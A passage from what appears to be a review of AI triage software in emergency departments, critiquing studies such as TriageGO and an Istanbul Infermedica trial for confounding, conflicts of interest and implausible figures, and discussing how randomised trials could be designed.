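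The median stay fell from 311 minutes by 19 minutes, or by 15.6 minutes (5%) after adjustment for other factors. Levin and colleagues attribute the 9.6% rise in visits between the two periods to capacity freed by the shorter stays. In their own model, however, a 5% shorter stay makes room for only about 5% more visits. Their estimate that the hospitals' margin grew by $12.6 million depends on this attribution, and they acknowledge that unmeasured confounding would affect the estimate.

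Several of the researchers have a financial interest in the product. Johns Hopkins University developed the software and licensed it to Radiometer, a subsidiary of Danaher. The university, Scott Levin and Jeremiah Hinson are entitled to royalties, and both men work for another Danaher subsidiary. Andrew Taylor, who led the 2025 study, has research funding from a third Danaher subsidiary. Hinson was also an author of that study. These ties are a reason to want independent researchers to replicate the results, though they do not make the figures wrong.

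### The Infermedica study and its odds ratio

*Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) reports a much larger effect. Over 23 days in 2024, nurses at a state hospital in Istanbul triaged 18,000 adults, 6,000 each with Infermedica (commercial software that scores risk from symptoms), the ESI and the Manchester system. The odds of dying in the department with Infermedica were 0.39 times those with Manchester (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.47) and 0.61 times those with the ESI.

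The article describes the patients as randomised in one place and the study as observational in another. Randomisation should have produced similarly ill groups, but 20.0% of the Manchester patients were in the "poor risk" group, against 9.9% of the Infermedica patients, a difference that would almost never arise by chance between groups of 6,000. If nearly all deaths occurred among poor-risk patients and the triage system made no difference, this imbalance alone would give an odds ratio for death of about 0.48 for Infermedica compared with Manchester. The imbalance cannot explain Infermedica's advantage over the ESI, because the ESI group had a similar share of poor-risk patients (10.2%).

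The analysis adjusts for vital signs and other illnesses, which should reduce the imbalance. It also adjusts for triage category, which creates a problem because the system under test assigns the category. If Infermedica puts only the sickest patients in its urgent category and Manchester includes milder cases, the two groups of urgent patients differ in how sick they are.

The death rates are hard to believe. Judging by the width of the confidence interval, roughly 2.5% of the Infermedica patients and 6% of the Manchester patients died in the department. In Nguyen's Boston data, about 6% of all adult visits ended in either death or early intensive care. The Istanbul study included many elderly people, but it excluded patients who arrived unstable or needed immediate life-saving treatment. That exclusion also means the study cannot show whether the software recognises the most urgent patients.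 The article's definition of "recovered" includes patients who died in the department, which is presumably a slip but adds to the doubt about how the study counted outcomes.

The triage error results have similar faults. Two physicians reviewed 300 charts per group for errors, but the results table gives error counts out of 6,000. The percentages correspond to errors in about three of the 300 charts for Infermedica and eight of the 300 for Manchester, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

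Seven months after the last patient, the ethics committee approved the study as an analysis of routine data with no intervention beyond standard care. But the hospital's standard triage has three colours, and nurses had 24 hours of training to use the three study systems. Boğa declares no ties to the companies and warns against causal conclusions. The odds ratio cannot be used to estimate how AI triage affects deaths.

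### Randomised trials

Reviewers disagree about whether AI triage has been tested in randomised trials. *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments* covers six studies from 2020 to 2025 and describes them as observational, cross-sectional or system-development studies. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence–Based Nursing Interventions for Chronic Illness Care*, a review of reviews, lists a 2025 review by Yi and colleagues with seven studies, five of them labelled randomised. The two sets seem to overlap, since each has two studies from Greece, one each from South Korea, Germany, Taiwan and China, and a smallest study of 146 patients. Yi's group apparently also assessed the studies with STROBE, a checklist for observational research, so the randomised label is doubtful.

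Randomised trials of clinical AI are feasible. In *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, Han, Acosta and colleagues found 86 such trials, mostly in medical imaging, and 81% reported positive primary results. In *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, the review with the pooled AUC of 0.874, Ashour, Sami and colleagues (2026) call for prospective testing at several centres before routine use in triage.

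A field trial at Mayo Clinic Arizona comes close to what is needed, although it tested where to send patients, not how urgent they were. According to HospiMedica's *Simple Triage Protocol Reduces Emergency Department Length of Stay*, researchers used a model to predict from triage information which patients would need a bed, then turned the results into a decision tree that staff could follow without software. Over 13 weeks and 11,015 patients, the average stay fell by 11 minutes (4.2%). The inputs included the nurse's ESI level, so the rule supplements the nurse's triage.

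The simplest way to run a trial of triage suggestions is to randomise patients, but patients compete for the same beds. If the software moves one patient up the queue, someone else waits longer, and that person may be in the control group. Comparing the groups' waiting times would then overstate the time the software saves. Nurses would also apply what they learned with one group to the other.

Randomising days or weeks avoids much of this, since everyone in the department on a given day is triaged the same way. Each department can then be compared with itself in the same season. In a *stepped-wedge* trial, departments instead adopt the software one at a time in random order, and those still waiting serve as the comparison group. TriageGO's staggered start resembled this design, but three departments are too few for random ordering to balance out the differences between them.

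The main outcome should be one that does not change merely because a nurse accepts the model's suggestion, such as the time to treatment for patients with a dangerous condition. Researchers who choose missed critical illness need a large trial. Nurses in Boston gave a less urgent level to 12.4% of patients with a critical outcome. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall to 10%, a trial would need about 2,700 critical patients in each group, or some 44,000 visits. Randomising whole days or departments would raise that number because of the design effect.
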